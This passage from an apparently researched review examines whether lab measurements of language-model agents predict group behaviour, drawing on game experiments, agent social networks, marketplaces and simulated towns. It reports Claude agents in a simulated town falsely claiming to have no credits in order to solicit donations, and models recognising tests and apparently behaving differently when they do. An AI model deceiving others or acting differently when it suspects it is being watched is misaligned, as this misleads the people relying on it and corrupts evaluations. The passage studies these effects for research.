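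A guess of 20 makes sense if people reason only one or two steps ahead, so these models did not treat people as perfectly rational here. Liu and colleagues, however, found that models overestimate people's rationality in choices between gambles.

Nearly all of the change came from replacing people with AIs. Adding "like you" lowered guesses by only about one point on average. Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, but the models may simply associate AI players with textbook game theory.

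Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found effects that were harder to predict. In their two-player public goods game, each player received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute. They told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or the same model as itself. The second description was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed when it was told it was playing itself.

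| Model | Both cooperative, first prompt | Both cooperative, reworded | Both selfish, first prompt | Both selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the first prompt, models with cooperative instructions gave less to a partner described as a copy of themselves, and models with selfish instructions gave more. Most of these effects shrank, and some reversed, under a reworded prompt that also dropped the request for reasoning and the reminder of the partner's name in every round. When four actual copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with cooperative instructions, they gave up to 2.5 points more if they were told they were copies.

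Knowing that a partner is a copy helps only in some games. Suppose two copies of a model must pick different tasks without communicating. If each picks the first task with probability $q$, they succeed with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most one half. Two different models with opposite habits could succeed every time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing they shared an identity helped some models in games that reward identical choices but was a handicap in games that require different ones. The benefits for pairs did not carry over reliably to larger teams.

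### What a forecast for a mixed group needs

To predict how a mixed group will behave, researchers need to know how each model responds, round by round, to different kinds of partner. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. If the two played each other and behaved the same way, Gemini would defect while Claude cooperated in more than half of their final rounds. The prediction also has to account for what the real group's prompt tells agents about their partners.

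A prediction must also account for which other models are in the group. Five models can fill six seats in 210 different combinations, ignoring seat order. Huynh and colleagues tested 55 of them, none with more than two models. To predict the rest, researchers would need a rule for how each model plays. Simple rules already fit Gemini and Qwen well. Paying 2 until the outcome is settled and nothing afterward matches 99% of Gemini's moves, and paying 2 in every round except the last matches 94% of Qwen's.

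Even when predictions of single moves are highly accurate, some can still be wrong in a given game, because each game contains 60 moves. If each prediction has an independent 99% chance of being right, all 60 will be right in only about 55% of games. Many errors would be harmless if the group collects far more than it needs, but if it is heading for exactly 120, a single error could mean that the group fails when it was predicted to succeed. Operators therefore need to know how much margin a group has as well as how its members usually behave.

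## How far laboratory predictions carry over to agents in use

The most accurate forecasts so far come from experiments in which agents had little memory, few possible actions and a fixed prompt. An agent in use may run for months on its owner's instructions, and its prompt fills with memories, messages and web pages that no researcher tested. Social networks for agents, marketplaces and long simulations offer some evidence of how groups behave under these conditions.

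### A year on a social network for agents

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every account is run by a language model. A person creates each agent by writing a short description of a character, called a backstory. The platform then repeatedly prompts the agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying or following another account, and gives it a memory of its past actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts and interactions made by 32,000 of these agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

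Agents were 1.9 times as likely to follow an agent that wrote about similar things as to follow a random one. The similarity already existed when they connected, before they could have influenced each other much.

The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold over a year, even among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory, while agents' posts drifted away from their backstories. Social influence is one possible explanation. Another is that agents were converging on a common style whether or not they were connected, since posts across the platform became easier for a detector to identify as machine-written. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the platform ran agents on a pool of different models, and changes in that pool could have had a similar effect. Hashemi and Macy describe their study as descriptive, not causal.

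About 31% of the agents wrote at least one post that an automated tool scored as toxic. Toxic human users tend to follow one another, and toxic agents did so less. On a scale from 0 (toxicity makes no difference to who follows whom) to 1 (complete separation), two human networks scored 0.125 and 0.150, and the agents scored 0.064. Agents also sorted themselves less by politics (0.13, compared with 0.58 for people). But a different measure of political polarisation gave the opposite result, 0.78 for agents and 0.33 to 0.42 for people, so it is unclear which group was more politically divided.

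Hashemi and Macy also trained a classifier to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. Using only the agent's backstory, it scored 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score modestly, to 69. Each leaning was an average over posts the agent had already written, so the classifier was not forecasting future behaviour.

### How much of Moltbook did people steer?

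People on Chirper.ai left their agents alone after writing the backstory, whereas owners on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for agents that opened in January 2026, could intervene at any time. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments that about 185,000 active agents wrote in Moltbook's first eight months.

Many of Moltbook's statistics resemble Reddit's. A few posts drew a large share of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments as another had only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. The similarities are weak evidence that the agents behave like people, because Moltbook copies Reddit's design, and a feed that promotes popular posts could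 create some of these patterns by itself.

It is also unclear how many of the posts came from agents acting on their own. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and a flaw in the site let people post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used posting times to estimate how often people intervened. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, while a person can prompt one at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated

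$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}},$$

which is 0 for perfectly regular posting. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% had a value above 1, which Li classifies as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding a religion and claiming to be conscious. None started with a clearly autonomous agent.

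The share of autonomous agents is probably higher than 15.3%. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group even though nobody interferes with it. The platform also went offline for 44 hours during the study. An agent with 18 gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours has a coefficient of about 1.6, and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the long gap. Li found that irregular agents were heavily overrepresented among the first to return after the shutdown, when owners had to log their agents back in. This suggests irregular agents had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show who decided what they posted.

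Regular timing does not rule out steering by owners either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners' configuration files determine what a Moltbook agent believes, which topics it discusses and how it writes, although some owners leave more freedom than others. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) could not confirm that all the accounts it studied were machines. To forecast what happens on such a platform, researchers would have to predict the behavior of the agents' owners as well as that of the models.

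### Agents that trade for their owners

The division of labour was clearer in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace where Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's employees. People set the goals and the negotiating style, and the agents made all the individual moves. The Decoder reports that the marketplace ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 participants, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and how their agent should negotiate, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions. The agents then haggled without checking in with the participants, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

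Anthropic ran a parallel experiment without telling participants, giving some of them Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger model got better results, but people with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage. An operator could probably have predicted this ranking from general tests of ability. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a more controlled sequel, Project Swap, in which the choice of model affected negotiations more than the owner's instructions did. If that holds elsewhere, measurements of a model could remain useful even when owners customise their agents.

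### Stable and destructive worlds

In 2026, several news outlets reported that Claude agents had built a peaceful society while Grok agents had turned to crime and died out. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the original report, placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, lasting memories, and access to real-world news and weather. They could vote on new laws, and they died if they ran out of energy. Four worlds each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models.

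The table combines results from the original report with crime counts from Gizmodo for Gemini, and from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) for Grok and GPT-5-mini. Crimes here are punches, thefts and arson.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
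| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The Claude world looks best on crime and worst on deception. Its agents repeatedly told others that they had no credits left and needed a donation, although the records showed that they did have credits. (The count leaves out 11 further cases in which Claude agents had announced that they were running experiments on deception.)

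The Grok agents' crimes probably didn't cause their extinction, although Angelo (2026) reported the two together in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that the agents appear to have died from a lack of energy. That fits the other results, since the Gemini agents committed far more crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and all died.

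Akkil and colleagues report only one run of each world, which is a serious weakness. They say that they ran each world several times and that the general outcome was consistent, but they make no statistical claims. The original software is not public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version and ran it 95 times, using only Grok. In three runs with the same rules and no enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and the number of survivors from 2 to 7. These runs lasted only three simulated days and used a newer Grok model, so the original may have been more stable. Even so, one run per model is too few to show how much of the difference between worlds comes from chance.

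The prompts also encouraged some of the conflict. They banned violence but told agents they could gain influence if they "assert social dominance through physical interactions", such as punching and intimidation. One agent, Anchor, was assigned to manufacture "productive conflict", and its suggested methods included physical confrontations. In two of the rebuilt version's studies, Anchor committed 90% and 86% of all crimes. That version counted intimidation as a crime and made crime more rewarding, so Anchor's share may have been smaller in the original.

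Every world used the same roles, so the prompts alone cannot explain why Claude and Gemini behaved so differently. But the result covers only four models in one town design that both rewarded and prohibited violence, and the ranking might have been different without the conflict-seeking role.

The mixed world has a further problem, because each model played only two or three of the ten roles. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. However, Grok had also lost its most aggressive role, Anchor, which a Gemini agent played in the mixed world. Losing that role is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the risk researcher committed crimes in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok. The role does not guarantee violence either, because Gemini's Anchor committed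 just 3 of the mixed world's 237 crimes. Repeating the mixed world with the roles rotated among the models would separate the effects of role, model and neighbours.

### Prompts that give away the expected result

Prompts that produce the behaviour under study are a common problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents should have varied *profiles*, real *interaction* and lasting *memory*. The prompt should exert *minimal control* over their behaviour, the agents should be *unaware* of what the experiment tests, and researchers should check claims about people against *realistic* human data. Only 14 simulations clearly met all six requirements.

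Six recent models checked whether each simulation's instructions steered the agents unnecessarily, and on average they flagged the instructions in 50.6% of simulations. This figure is very uncertain, because Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged about 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra 72%, and the models agreed only moderately with human judges on a small sample. The models often flagged prompts for giving an agent a personality, which human experts considered a legitimate way to make a group more varied.

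Repeating an experiment without the suspect instruction gives stronger evidence. Agents in one earlier study of fake news were told to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. With that instruction, 56% of agents believed the false story by the end, compared with 33% without it. An operator relying on the first figure would have overestimated how far the story would spread among agents without the instruction.

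In the original version of another repeated experiment, an agent read a summary of how many others had chosen each answer, much like the agents in the resharing and majority-force experiments. When agents instead had to work out the others' opinions from a discussion, they conformed less. The odds of changing an answer were about 1.5 times as high with the summary as with the discussion. A response function measured with counts could therefore overestimate conformity among agents that converse.

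Some results disappeared, but in an experiment on how social networks grow, a few agents still attracted a large share of the connections after the researchers hid how many friends each agent had and let agents get to know one another through conversation.

### Models that recognise a test

A neutral prompt can still describe a famous experiment. When asked to infer each simulation's purpose from its instructions, the six models were right 65.2% of the time. They recognised about 84% of the studies of strategic games and 91% of those on public goods and shared resources, but only 25% of those on open-ended societies. The games that researchers use most to profile models are thus among the easiest to recognise.

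An earlier check with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* interprets the increase as a sign that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the earlier check covered only 39 papers, so the different selection of studies may explain some of the increase.

Recognition distorts a measurement only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model cooperates with probability $a$ when it recognises a test and $b$ when it doesn't, and recognises a fraction $r$ of tests. A researcher will measure an average cooperation rate of

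$$c = ra + (1-r)b.$$

Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time when it recognises a test ($a$) and 60% of the time when it doesn't ($b$). If it recognises half of the tests, its measured cooperation rate is 75%. If its successor has the same $a$ and $b$ but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate rises to 84%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, both versions would cooperate 60% of the time.

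An experiment on friendships and rivalries provides some evidence that such a change happens. According to balance theory, a classic idea in social psychology, people avoid situations in which two of their friends are enemies. When agents saw a list of who was friends with whom, they often named the theory in their reasoning, and 61% of the groups of three ended up balanced. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, only 34% of the groups did. Recognizing the theory probably contributed to the difference, but agents also had less information when they relied on conversation, so some groups may have stayed unbalanced because their members misjudged who was friends with whom.

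Researchers can measure how much recognizing an experiment affects a model's behavior by disguising the setting while keeping the incentives and information the same. Asking the model what the experiment tests is not enough, because a model may be able to identify a test without considering that question as it plays. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) partly disguised the prisoner's dilemma in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* by renaming the moves "green" and "brown". Researchers would also need to run the undisguised version to see whether the disguise changed anything.

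### When the instructions or the model change

A measurement can also go out of date after deployment. Anthropic let a Claude agent run a small shop. The agent lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models and rewrote the instructions. A response function measured on the first agent would have been of little use for the second. Because the model and the instructions both changed, we can't tell from comparing the two phases which change made the difference.

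An agent can change its own prompt too. In Emergence World, the software rebuilt each agent's prompt at every turn from its memories, its relationships and core beliefs the agent had written. By the second week, two agents that started with the same model and role could be responding to very different text. To predict their behavior, a tester would have to sample the kinds of history that agents accumulate. Researchers did this for the naming game, but Emergence World has far more possible histories.

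### Realistic groups of unrealistic individuals

Checking only whether a simulated group behaves like a real one isn't enough, even though single agents are hard to test, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues show. They repeated a large experiment in which people had played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network, this time using nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose Llama 4 for closer study because its group behaved most like the human one, so some of the agreement between the two groups resulted from that choice.

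As in the human experiment, cooperation fell at first and then settled at similar levels on a regular grid and on a network where some players had many more neighbours. The players' individual behaviour was less realistic than this group pattern.

| Players | Average cooperation | Spread between individuals (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| People, grid | 36.8% | 17.0 points |
| Llama 4, grid | 29.1% | 6.9 points |
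| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 15.8 points |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 31.4% | 14.8 points |

On the grid, the Llama agents varied much less than the people, some of whom cooperated often and others rarely. The agents also followed different rules from people. After a round in which they had cooperated, their chance of cooperating again differed from people's by about 40 percentage points, averaged over different numbers of cooperating neighbours. After a round in which they had defected, they responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the 40-point gap to about 26 points.

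A simple calculation shows why this matters for prediction. Let $x$ be the share of players who cooperated in the last round. In one group, every agent cooperates with probability 0.3 whatever the others do. In another, the probability is $0.15 + 0.5x$. Both groups settle at 30% cooperation, so their long-run averages look the same. Now suppose an operator replaces a fifth of each group with agents that always cooperate. The first group rises to

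$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 44\%.$$

In the second, the remaining agents respond to the newcomers and to one another, and cooperation settles at about 53%. Someone who knew only the original 30% could not have predicted which would happen. Records of each agent's choices and of what it saw before choosing would show the difference.

### Has anyone checked a forecast?

Nobody appears to have published a study that used measurements made before deployment to forecast how a group of agents would behave, then compared the forecast with what happened. The successful predictions of cascades and conventions were for simulations that used the same prompts as the measurements. Researchers found the link between game profiles and scientific teamwork in models whose teamwork they had already measured.

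Akkil and colleagues suggest that researchers could predict a simulated world's later course from its first days, because the worlds had clearly diverged within a week. They did not test this on new runs, and a week would have been too late for the Grok world, where every agent died within four days.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues came closest to checking a forecast, by registering their predictions before each of their four studies. Several of the predictions about agents' behaviour were wrong. They expected the most crime in worlds without punishment, but those worlds had 191 crimes, compared with 267 and 260 in the two sets of worlds where agents could report crimes and have the offenders punished. They also expected victims to stop filing complaints that never led to anything. Instead, complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, while crimes against those agents only about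 doubled.

These predictions came mostly from ideas about how people respond to punishment rather than from measurements of Grok, so we can learn little about response functions from their failure. A fair test would require measuring the agents with their owners' actual instructions and realistic memories, then recording a forecast before they start to interact. It would also need several separate groups and a simple forecast for comparison, such as that each group will keep behaving as it did in its first week.
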